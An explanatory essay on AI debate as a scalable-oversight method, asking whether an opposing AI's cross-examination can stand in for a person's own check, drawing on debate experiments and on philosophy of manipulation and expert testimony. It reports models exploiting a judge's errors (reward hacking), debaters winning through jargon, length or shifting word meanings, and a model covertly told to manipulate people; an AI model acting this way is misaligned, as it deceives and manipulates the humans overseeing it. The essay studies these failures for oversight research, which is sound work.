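# Can cross-examination by an opposing AI replace a human's own check of an AI's claims?

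## What does it mean to let an opposing AI check a claim for you?

AI debate is a proposed method for judging an AI system's output when the person responsible cannot judge it alone. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a human, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and the human decides which one is right. The method is part of scalable oversight, a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists it among the primary approaches in that field. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems.

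AI systems now also give people outside the laboratories derivations, audits and plans that they could not have produced themselves. Reading such an argument is not enough to decide whether to accept its conclusion, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

Suppose an engineer at a water utility must approve or reject a change to how the plant disinfects its water. An AI system has concluded from a 40-step calculation that the change is safe. Some steps are arithmetic, but others take a constant from a published table, assume something about flow or temperature, or use chemistry that the engineer never studied. She cannot redo the calculation, but she must eventually decide.

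### Four ways to treat the calculation

Direct verification, in which she goes through the evidence and every step herself, would give her the best grounds for signing, but she cannot do it here.

She could trust the AI. That may be reasonable if she knows how often it gets such calculations right, but in practice she seldom will. Asking it to explain its answer helps less than one would hope. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that a model's explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. They also cite a fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

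A person could accept only claims that she can check in pieces. A local check tests one small step or fact that she can verify unaided, such as by looking something up in a table or rerunning one line of arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues work out when a series of local checks justifies accepting a whole claim. In their example, a conference organiser wants to know whether a long schedule contains any conflict. If the schedule has to meet J requirements and the organiser tests one of them at random, a faulty schedule fails the test with probability at least 1/J, no matter how the AI answers.

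This guarantee is real but weak for the engineer. Suppose exactly one of the forty steps is wrong. One random check finds it with probability 1/40, and ten different checks find it with probability 1/4. To reach 95 per cent she has to check 38 steps, which is almost the same as direct verification. She also needs to be able to check any step that is chosen, and she can't check some of the chemistry. If she still insists on local checks, she will reject many sound calculations.

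Or she could have a second AI, as capable as the first, attack the calculation. The second system goes through all forty steps and picks the most vulnerable. Say it objects to step 23, which takes the speed at which the disinfectant kills microbes from a table for water at 20 degrees Celsius, when the plant's winter intake runs at 5 degrees. The engineer reads the heading of the table and then the temperature log. After two local checks and a few minutes she knows that the calculation as it stands does not support its conclusion. (She does not know that the change is unsafe. A corrected step 23 might lead to the same answer.)

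The case is harder when the objection fails. Suppose the table does cover cold water after all, and the opponent has no better objection. The claim has then survived, meaning that an opponent with a reason to refute it has failed to do so to the judge's satisfaction. The engineer has looked at only one of the forty steps. Any confidence she now has in the other thirty-nine rests on inferring that the opponent examined them, would have recognised an error, and stood to gain by naming one.

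The words "to the judge's satisfaction" also matter, because a judge can dismiss a correct objection. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe two exchanges over computer programs in which a weaker AI model served as judge. The first program had to decide whether a tree with n nodes could have subtree sizes adding up to s. It only tested whether s was smaller than n, although the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. When a critic named the correct bound and offered the case n = 3, s = 3, the judge worked it through, found that the minimum was 5, and reversed its verdict. In the second exchange, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed at n = 0. The judge wrote a table of checks that included a special case the code did not contain, so it dismissed the objection and the faulty program survived.

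### The 2018 proposal

In this literature, a debater is an AI (or in some experiments a human expert) that argues for one answer. The judge is a person or weaker model that cannot settle the whole question alone and must decide which debater is right.

In the game that Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum and each debater is trained to maximise its own chance of winning, so neither benefits from letting the other's errors pass.

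In their example, two AIs debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when a debater expects that no further statement will change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali after Bob's first answer, having forgotten the passport.

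The judge in this story never sees all the considerations for and against each destination. Irving and colleagues picture those considerations as a tree in which every possible point branches into every possible reply. The tree is far too large to show to anyone, and a debate follows one path through it. They compare this with the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and can reasonably conclude from a single game that the winner is the stronger player. The judge can learn something about the whole tree from one path only because strong opponents chose that path. The engineer makes the same inference about her thirty-nine unread steps.

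This kind of check depends on an assumption that the 2018 paper states outright: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies where neither player gains by changing strategy alone). They offer this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

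Intuitively, an opposing AI can help because a lie has to fit everything around it, so finding one place where it doesn't fit is enough to refute it. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters who can see a photograph that the judge cannot. Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is a cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed that the animal is a dog, has to call the spot a blade of grass, and Alice can then ask why there is no green just above or below it. The engineer's case works the same way as long as the error is in a single step and a temperature log can expose it. If the error were in a modelling assumption that runs through ten steps and takes a chemist an afternoon to explain, it might well be harder to refute than to defend. The 2018 paper raises the related worries that judges may believe what they want to hear, or be unable to follow arguments whose concepts they don't have.

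The paper's evidence was limited to one experiment, which involved no language and no humans. Two programs revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The classifier was right 59.4 per cent of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when the programs chose the six. In the 88.9 per cent case, the program arguing for a false digit had to name that digit at the start. When it could change its answer during the game, the program arguing for the true digit won only about 74 per cent of the time. The drop was an early sign that the method depends heavily on holding debaters to what they have said.

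Irving and colleagues also drew an analogy from a theorem in complexity theory. With perfect debaters, a judge capable only of short computations can settle questions far beyond what it could check alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) calls the step from that theorem to human judges "tempting" and argues that oversight research should centre on learning.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

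To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a version of the exchange without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version, called consultancy. A single expert argues for one answer while the judge asks questions, and the experimenters assign the expert the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains the model to give answers that sound right, even when they are false.

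Consultancy is also close to ordinary life. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. The engineer who questions the first AI about step 23 and gets a fluent reply is in one too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate made human judges more accurate than their prior beliefs, while consultancy did not.

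The comparison somewhat favors debate, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. No utility would buy such a system, and Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) concede in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that this makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They therefore added a variant in which the consultant chooses its own answer, and another in which the judge answers without help. Debate may beat consultancy and still leave the judge no more accurate than she would be alone.

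### Training a model and persuading a person

Debate has two uses, and much of the literature switches between them without saying so. The original use is training. Irving and colleagues note that once a system has learned from many debates, it can give a user its answer directly, without a debate. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of their paper, calls the method "a way to get a training signal for complex goals."

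Google DeepMind has since tried this at some scale. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to play both the author of a mathematical solution and its critic, with a weaker model as judge. When they trained the author without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its solutions got worse as its reward went up. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This worked only after the researchers capped the length of the critiques, because in preliminary runs without a cap the critic won almost every time by writing at length. They think that unless something restrains the players, they will probably learn to win through the judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which lays out how a developer might use debate training to argue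 that a system is safe, concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques."

In the other use, the engineer reads the exchange herself and forms a belief from it. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes the aim as getting reliable answers to factual questions that no human could otherwise answer. He says the judge should decide with confidence only after receiving fully satisfactory reasons, and should otherwise stay at 50–50, even when one debater plainly argued better. A judge who kept to that rule would end up understanding why the answer is right. Bowman accepts that the approach fails wherever the simplest argument for the truth is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 proposal was aimed at those cases. The engineer's calculation is probably one of them, so she has to rely on the claim having survived cross-examination rather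 than on understanding why it is right.

The question of legitimacy is most direct in this second use, because a system that has learned to win arguments is addressing the engineer while she makes up her mind. In training, a fooled judge produces a bad reward and, in time, a worse model. The two uses are connected, since training by debate is one way to produce the systems that will do the persuading. Irving and colleagues acknowledged the problem in a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They replied that other training methods can also teach a system to fool whoever rewards it, and that debate at least includes an opponent that has a reason to point this out.

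### Two questions

The engineer's new belief raises two questions. The first is whether the calculation's survival is good evidence for the belief, which depends on how much more often sound calculations survive an attack than unsound ones. The second is whether the belief has a legitimate cause. Influence is legitimate, roughly, when it changes a person's belief by giving her good reason to change it, and not by exploiting a weakness in her judgement. Philosophers disagree about where to draw that line.

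The two questions can have different answers. Imagine a debater that is nearly always right and nearly always wins by overwhelming the judge with jargon. An outsider who knew its record could treat its victories as excellent evidence. The engineer, who knows only that she felt outclassed, would hold a true belief for a bad reason. Something like this happens with real judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates about detective stories. They added rhetorical devices, including jargon, sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Overall, the devices pulled verdicts toward whichever side used them. A reader whom jargon tipped toward the real culprit got the right answer because of something that isn't evidence of guilt.

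A debater can win honestly and still steer the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show in a formal model that several accurate lines of argument may win the same debate, so a debater can choose one that also conveys something the judge never asked about. For example, the first AI might defend step 23 correctly but use only examples that make one chemical supplier look good.

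The check can also fail without any trickery. Suppose the table behind step 23 contains a misprint, and both AIs learned their chemistry from it. The opponent attacks the claim as hard as it can but finds no error. The engineer follows every objection, does each local check properly, and signs. The water may still be unsafe, even though her reasoning was sound and nobody exploited any weakness of hers.

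One might reply that legitimacy matters only as evidence about reliability. A debater that wins by using jargon when it is right can win the same way when it is wrong, so such a win is a reason to expect false beliefs later. On that view, the second question is just the first one asked about many debates instead of one. Anyone who thinks that manipulation wrongs a person even when it leads her to the truth will want to keep the two questions separate.

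## Can influence be legitimate when the person cannot check the claim?

Whether the engineer's belief has a legitimate cause depends partly on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers define in several competing ways. One common approach places manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons, and coercion, which forces her. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that an influence can fall between the two without being manipulation. Dressing up for a job interview, for example, is neither an argument nor a threat, but it doesn't seem manipulative.

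Two versions of the engineer's case help distinguish the definitions. In the plain version, the opponent's objection to step 23 fails, the opponent has no better objection, and she signs after reading that one step. In the jargon version, the AI defending the calculation answers every objection in technical language she can't follow, until she feels foolish for hesitating and signs. Most people will want a definition of manipulation to cover the jargon version, but whether it should cover the plain version is disputed.

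### Hidden influence, bypassed reason and trickery

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) hold in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence. In a companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that the manipulator targets and exploits weaknesses in how the other person makes decisions. On this account, the plain version doesn't seem manipulative. The engineer knows that two systems are trying to sway her, and she knows which steps she hasn't read. Her ignorance of chemistry is a weakness, but nobody exploits it.

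The account is less clear about what exactly has to be hidden. Klenk's candidates include the outcome the influencer wants, the psychological mechanism, and the way the message came about. The mechanism is a difficult case for AI debaters, because training reinforces whatever wording wins and the engineer has no idea why a particular phrasing works on her. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests measuring covertness roughly by how little people understand of a system's operation, and notes that many AI systems may already count as covert for this reason. If so, almost anything a language model tells anyone is covert, and only the requirement of exploitation can distinguish manipulation from other influence.

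The jargon version raises a different problem for the hidden-influence account, because the engineer may notice that the jargon is wearing her down. In a similar case from Klenk, an estate agent fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and the buyers know exactly what the smell is for. A defender of the account could say that the engineer notices the jargon but not how much it has changed her mind. Klenk also objects on moral grounds that if manipulation must be hidden, exposing it ends it, and the work of resisting falls on the victim. On the hidden-influence account, a debate opponent who said the other side was hiding behind jargon would end the manipulation, even if the engineer still signed out of embarrassment.

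Other philosophers look at what the influence does to a person's reasoning. Klenk attributes to Sunstein, among others, the idea that manipulation bypasses rationality. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between two ways of getting around it. Reason-bypassing influence works outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. Reason-countering influence triggers an emotion or desire that the person is aware of but that may go against her considered judgement. The jargon version fits the second kind well, because the engineer judges that she hasn't understood the reply but signs anyway out of embarrassment.

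Bypassing is harder to apply to the plain version. The engineer never deliberates about the steps she hasn't read. If getting someone to accept a claim without deliberating about it is manipulation, then she has been manipulated thirty-nine times. Klenk offers testimony as a counterexample. People often accept what they hear from a source they think well of without consciously reasoning about the claim, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. A patient who takes the antibiotic her doctor prescribes has not checked the pharmacology, and the engineer has not repeated the experiments behind the constants she reads from a published table. So influence is not illegitimate merely because the person cannot check the claim.

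A person's opinion of a source can be well or badly founded. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines someone listening with his eyes closed as a stranger describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener may reasonably believe the stranger. Then he opens his eyes and sees that the stranger is blindfolded. He has learned nothing new about the cars, but he no longer has good reason to believe the descriptions.

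Noggle's account of manipulation starts from the manipulator's intention. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes manipulation on this view as a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator takes to be norms of belief, desire or emotion. There is surely a norm against believing something because the case for it is hard to read, so the jargon version counts as manipulation if somebody is trying to make the engineer break that norm. It isn't obvious that anybody is, since the developers may have wanted only honest debates, and Klenk notes that most people think AI systems lack intentions. Carroll and colleagues offer a less demanding notion of intention, on which a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as planning how that behaviour affects its objective. A debater that used jargon whenever it was losing might meet that standard.

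In the plain version, Noggle's account alone isn't enough to determine whether the engineer violates a norm of belief when she accepts thirty-nine steps because an attack on them failed. That depends on what a person ought to believe when she can't check a claim, which is a question about evidence rather than manipulation.

On Klenk's own proposal, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its means weren't chosen to reveal reasons. For automated systems, one can ask about function instead of aim. A recommender system whose function is to show people whatever holds their attention is manipulative on this view, even if nobody intended to mislead anyone.

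Training preserves an AI debater's habits of argument because they won debates. On a strict reading of Klenk's criterion, both debaters are therefore manipulative, even in the plain version and even if everything they say is true. The most promising reply is to apply the criterion to the procedure as a whole. If debaters win by giving the judge good reasons, as Irving and colleagues hope, the contest has the function of revealing reasons even though neither debater has that function. If debaters win in some other way, the procedure is manipulative on Klenk's view, and that conclusion would be hard to dispute.

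The engineer's freedom to refuse doesn't settle whether the influence is legitimate. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and his co-authors, argues that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous. People who can't check a claim are also especially exposed to one form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists making a woman doubt her own judgement, so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice, as a manipulative tactic. The engineer rightly doubts her judgement about chemistry, but a debater that made her doubt whether she could read a temperature log would be creating the dependence it then relied on.

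### Can an opponent's scrutiny replace her own?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), sets a standard that the engineer seems unable to meet. In rational persuasion, a person is persuaded only if "the presented evidence withstands their rational scrutiny," where "their" refers to the person being persuaded. Manipulation circumvents or degrades that person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information.

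They distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always does some harm as a process because it fails to respect the person's deliberation, and it may also leave her worse off. Their experiments give some reason to treat the two separately. Across nine studies, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some read information cards, and others talked to a model that covertly argued for one option. In one condition the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another they gave it the same kind of covert goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

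In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers had told it to use them, and 8.8 per cent did when they had not. Yet the two versions of the model did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views on policy or their willingness to act on them. In the finance and health studies, the model that was told to manipulate did better on some measures. So we can't tell how someone's belief was changed just from the fact that it changed, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge the engineer's case by whether she ended up persuaded.

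On a strict reading of the definition, the engineer cannot be rationally persuaded that the calculation is sound, because she never scrutinises most of the evidence for it. An opponent's scrutiny would then be no substitute for her own. On a looser reading, she could be persuaded partly by evidence about the exchange itself, namely that a capable opponent stood to gain from naming an error and named none that held up. She can scrutinise that evidence by asking what the opponent gains by winning, whether it saw the whole calculation, and how often it has caught planted errors before. In 2024, El-Sayed and colleagues, a Google-led group that overlaps with the later team, used wording that suits this reading better. They allowed a rational persuader to offer relevant facts, sound reasons "or other forms of trustworthy evidence."

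The looser reading seems right, because the strict one would also rule out the doctor's advice. But it makes the opponent's scrutiny a poorer replacement for the engineer's own check than the phrase "stand in" suggests. The opponent is looking for whatever will win, not examining the calculation on her behalf. If it raises no objection, she can conclude only that it found no error it expected to be able to explain to her. The calculation could still contain an error that the opponent found but thought she would never understand.

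### Goldman's problem of two experts

Epistemologists have long asked how a layperson should treat experts whose claims she can't check, and Goldman describes several of their answers. John Hardwig held that a layperson can gain knowledge by relying on an expert, but that her reliance is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held that a person has some reason to believe what others tell her even if she knows nothing about their reliability. In Burge's version, she may accept what someone presents as true unless she has stronger reasons not to.

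Goldman objects that such a default does not help when two experts contradict each other. The listener may have some initial reason to believe each of them, but she can't end up entitled to believe both, so she needs evidence about the experts. AI debate puts the engineer in this position on purpose. If the rules assign the debaters opposite answers, she knows in advance that at least one is defending something false.

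Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use without becoming an expert herself:

- The arguments that each expert gives for her own view and against her rival's.
- Agreement from other experts. Their number alone proves little, since a guru's blind followers add nothing to what the guru said.
- Appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including the degrees and licences that they award.
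- The experts' interests and biases. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with funding from drug companies.
- The experts' track records, which he thinks may be the best source. In 2000 an ordinary person could not tell whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone who is there on the day can see whether the astronomer was right.

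He makes the point about agreement precise. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and a second expert Y agrees. Y's agreement adds something only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y would follow X equally often whether a claim was true or false, Y's agreement should not change the listener's confidence in the claim. This holds even if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time. An opponent that concedes a point to the first AI is in Y's position. A later section discusses what happens when the two AIs have learned the same mistakes.

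The engineer has mainly one of Goldman's five sources of evidence, the arguments themselves. She might also have a track record, if a developer tests both AIs on thousands of old questions and publishes the results. But that test would cover only questions people have been able to settle, and she is using an opposing AI because her question is still unsettled.

Goldman distinguishes two ways an argument can justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct justification, she becomes justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they support the conclusion. Bowman's 50–50 rule for judges comes close to requiring this. A novice will find direct justification hard to get because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. In indirect justification, she infers from how an expert argued that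 this expert knows more than the rival and is therefore more likely to be right. She lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion but has her own reasons to think that they are good. The engineer has direct justification for the temperature in step 23 but can have at most indirect justification for the steps she hasn't read.

The novice would base her inference on dialectical superiority, by which Goldman means more than skill in debating. Suppose that whenever the first expert offers evidence, the second offers an apparent rebuttal, and the first never rebuts anything in return. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are correct, but Goldman thinks a plausible explanation for the pattern is that the second expert has more information or a better method for using it.

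He is cautious about this, calling the proper use of indirect justification "a very delicate matter". An expert who replies quickly and smoothly may have thought the objection through before, or she may be a practised debater or a well-coached witness. At the end of the paper, he concludes that the novice's prospects justify neither elation nor gloom.

Goldman's inference also can't transfer to AI debate unchanged. It goes from performance to expertise and from expertise to truth, but the debaters in the proposal are equally capable and may be two copies of one model. If one of them argues better, greater expertise can't be the reason. It may have had the easier side to defend, given an answer the judge found appealing, or been lucky. If having the easier side explains most wins, and the true side is usually easier, the judge can infer directly that the winner is probably right. This inference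 needs a premise that Goldman did not use, the 2018 paper's assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers can at least test this assumption over many debates, unlike the relative knowledge of two human experts.

### The case for abandoning the problem

Levy (2024) argues in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use Goldman's criteria the way Goldman intends. He agrees that people rely on credentials, consensus and track records, and can gain knowledge by doing so. But he says that applying the criteria properly when real doubt exists takes expertise that novices lack.

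Levy criticizes dialectical superiority most strongly. Smooth rebuttals show familiarity with the issues and rhetorical skill, and an industry's paid advocate can have both. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. The other criteria have similar problems. Consensus is evidence only if the experts are suitably independent, but scientists in every field rightly defer to one another a great deal, and only an insider can tell how much deference is too much. In lasting disputes, both sides have credentialed experts, and they also disagree about each other's track records. For example, economists and epidemiologists still disagree about the effects of lockdowns.

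Levy compares the novice who settles such disputes to an epistemic trespasser, an expert who judges questions outside her own field. Philosophers generally treat a trespasser's verdicts as unreliable, and Levy sees no reason to trust a novice's more. He thinks people actually use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust the people who hold their degrees, while someone who trusts the wrong institutions will apply the same criteria just as conscientiously and get the wrong answer.

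If Levy is right, the engineer who infers anything from the failed attack is trespassing too. Levy gives one of several possible replies in a footnote. Judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one, because the judge can build on what the experts agree about. If both AIs accept every step except step 23, the engineer only has to judge their disagreement about that step, which she may be competent to do.

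His examples also come from disputes that have lasted for years, such as the one about climate change. Levy says that if track records could settle these disputes, people would already have used them. That is a fair point about disputes that persist, but their persistence is also a reason to expect that they are harder than average. People have spent years funding confusion about climate change, which makes that dispute harder to settle than a question about the engineer's disinfectant.

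The complaint about polished advocates assumes that one side is more polished, an advantage that should largely disappear between equally capable AIs. But two superb advocates may still leave the judge with no basis for deciding, or with only her prejudices.

Elizabeth Anderson, writing before Levy, was more optimistic about laypeople. According to *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023), she argued that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could reliably judge whom to believe about climate change, partly by noticing that deniers avoid peer review. Levy would answer that this works only for someone who already trusts peer review.

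That seems correct, but it may matter less than Levy suggests. His own remedy is better institutions. When trade between strangers grew and buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and regulation, and Levy thinks people urgently need equivalents for knowledge. Cross-examination by an opposing AI might become one if a body that the engineer has good reason to trust tested it and published how often it fails. She would then trust the verdict because she trusts that body, and much of her justification would come from the testing and rather little from the exchange she watched.

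Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo make a different criticism of Goldman. They say that he and his successors write as if novices were competent and unbiased, and differed from experts only in knowledge. They draw on Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people assess messages, which found that people do use cues much like Goldman's: past performance, majority opinion, and the source's access to information. But people also depart from these habits in systematic ways. According to Mercier, someone too tired to evaluate a message properly usually becomes more stubborn, not more gullible. A tired engineer might therefore reject a sound calculation, which is also a failure of the method.

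### Conditions for legitimate reliance, and who would reject them

None of these authors lists conditions for legitimately relying on a claim because it survived an opponent, but their arguments together suggest some. Survival has to track truth. The opponent has to be independent and motivated. The judge has to be competent at what is left for her to judge, and she has to know how the procedure works.

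Surviving cross-examination is evidence that a claim is true if sound claims survive considerably more often than unsound ones on similar questions. Otherwise, the opposing AI's failure to refute a claim gives a person little reason to believe it. Burge and Foley might object that she needs no evidence of reliability before believing what someone tells her. But Burge makes an exception when there are stronger reasons not to believe, and knowing that a system's training rewarded it for winning her over is plausibly such a reason. A more serious objection is that even a reliable test is not enough to make the influence legitimate, because Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation does harm whatever its results.

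The requirement that the opponent be independent and motivated comes from Goldman's inequality and his point about interests. An opponent that can't see the first AI's errors, or gains nothing from pointing them out, will stay silent whether or not the calculation is sound. Someone who cares only about reliability could reject this condition. If the first AI has been right on 10,000 similar calculations and wrong on two, the engineer may not need an opponent, just as she doesn't need one for a pressure gauge. Levy would accept the condition in principle but doubt that the engineer could ever tell whether it holds.

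An engineer can easily be competent at what is left to judge if the exchange leaves her with a table heading and a temperature log, but competence is harder if she has to weigh two accounts of reaction kinetics. Levy would say that judges usually lack this competence in the cases people care about. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo's work suggests that some judges will have it and others won't, so nobody can establish it for "the human judge" in general. The requirement doesn't matter to anyone who treats the verdict as a mere instrument reading, because a judge with an odd but steady tendency to be swayed by the truth would then do just as well.

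The last condition is that the judge knows how the procedure works: that both sides want to win, that she sees only part of the dispute, and roughly how often the method errs. Susser and his co-authors have the clearest reason to insist on this condition, since it means the influence isn't hidden. Carroll and colleagues add that a person can't consent to an influence she is unaware of. An externalist about knowledge, who holds that a person can know something without access to what justifies her belief, would say that the engineer can learn from a reliable procedure she doesn't understand, just as people learn from their eyesight without knowing how it works. Klenk would warn that knowing about an influence doesn't stop it from working, as with the house buyers, who knew about the cookies.

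Some people would reject the whole list because they think a person should accept a claim only if she could check any step she chose on its own. The strict reading of Akbulut and colleagues' definition leads towards this view. It is attractive because if the engineer can verify each step, a debater can't benefit from her ignorance of chemistry, and she doesn't have to guess what an opponent would have noticed.

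Local checks rest on testimony too. When the engineer reads a rate from the table, she relies on whoever measured it, and when she reads the log, she relies on whoever calibrated the thermometer. Levy observes that scientists also rely on testimony, since co-authors often can't replicate each other's work and have to trust that it was done carefully. A defender of local checking can reply that the people who published the table weren't trying to persuade the engineer, whereas the debater was. That is a good reason to trust the table more, but it concerns motives and track records, so the defender is now using the same kind of evidence as everyone else. Requiring local checks still makes sense as a policy where a wrong acceptance would be disastrous and a wrong refusal would do little harm. The engineer's case may not be like that, if refusing means that the plant keeps a process that disinfects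 less well.

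## How does cross-examination reduce a claim to something a person can check?

The engineer would have to check forty steps to verify the whole disinfection calculation. If the opposing AI names step 23 as faulty, she only has to check that step. The opponent does the searching, so she would still have only one step to check if the calculation were a million steps long.

The opponent needs to see every step written out before it can name a faulty one. Suppose the first AI's working has 40 steps, which is too long to print, so it gives only its starting data and its conclusion. The two AIs can still narrow their disagreement by halving. The first AI states its result after step 20. If the opponent accepts that figure, the error must lie in steps 21 to 40, since the AIs agree about what goes into those steps and disagree about what comes out. If the opponent rejects the figure, there must be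 an error in steps 1 to 20. The first AI then states its result at the middle of the disputed half, and they repeat this until only one step is in dispute.

If the error is at step 23, the opponent accepts the result after step 20, rejects the results after steps 30, 25 and 23, and accepts the one after step 22. These five rounds isolate step 23. Finding an error at another step might take six, because five halvings can distinguish at most 32 steps. A million steps would take twenty rounds.

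The engineer checks the last remaining step without having to decide who is right about any of these intermediate figures. During the halving, the first AI already committed to that step's input and output.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes both procedures for computer programs. The final check may not involve the concepts that the AIs argued about. The slides for the paper give the example of a hypothetical AI that claims it can reverse the one-way function on which Bitcoin relies. Its explanation depends on an invented operation called "centriphylation", which means nothing to the judge. But the opponent supplies a file of inputs on which it expects the method to fail, the first AI hands over its code, and the code doesn't work.

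Halving requires each intermediate statement to contain everything that the later steps use. For arithmetic that means a few numbers with their units, but an argument in ordinary language might need a page of definitions. If the debater gives a one-line summary instead, the summary's meaning can change between rounds.

### A dishonest debater changes what its words mean

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people at OpenAI in 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, and the other defended a wrong one. One question was how the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time within ten minutes.

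The researchers' early debates, in free text, didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to take control of the conversation. Some broke the problem down incorrectly, then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. The researchers also thought debates went worse when the honest debater could only attack the other side's argument than when it built its own. The engineer's opposing AI only attacks, so it may have the same problem.

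The researchers structured the debate so that each side argues for its position in two to four short claims and objects to the other's claims. A debater can concede an objection or contest it. The next round deals with one contested objection, and the judge's decision on the final, narrow round settles the whole debate. The researchers let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue so that the test wouldn't make the method look better than it is.

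With this structure in place, the main problem became debaters shifting the meaning of their terms. One debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the edge. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the trapped air, or only the ice that remains. The remaining ice does displace more water than before, but the tub overflows only if the total displacement rises, and it doesn't. The debater could mean the ice alone when the opponent challenged the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent challenged the claim that water spills over.

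The same trick would defeat halving in the engineer's case. Suppose the first AI's statement after step 20 is that the water spends 45 minutes in contact with the disinfectant. This is true on average. But some water takes a shorter path through the tank, and steps 21 to 40 need a minimum time that nearly all the water reaches, which is less than 45 minutes. If the opponent attacks the first half, the first AI says it meant the average, and if the opponent attacks the second half, the first AI says it meant the minimum. Each half is sound on one reading, and the opponent has to choose a half before it knows which reading the first AI will give.

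The opponent could try to explain the equivocation to the engineer, but Barnes and colleagues found that this worked only sometimes, because the explanation is hard to follow and uses up the judge's attention. They expected the problem to get much worse with concepts less familiar than volume and displacement. The judge also can't rule against whoever is ambiguous, because an honest debater limited to 250 characters will be ambiguous too.

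### Questions to a copy that does not know where they lead

Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of its opponent, as the opponent was when it made the claim, so the copy hasn't seen anything that came afterwards. The debater can ask a question several times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer it likes. This happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what a debater quotes.

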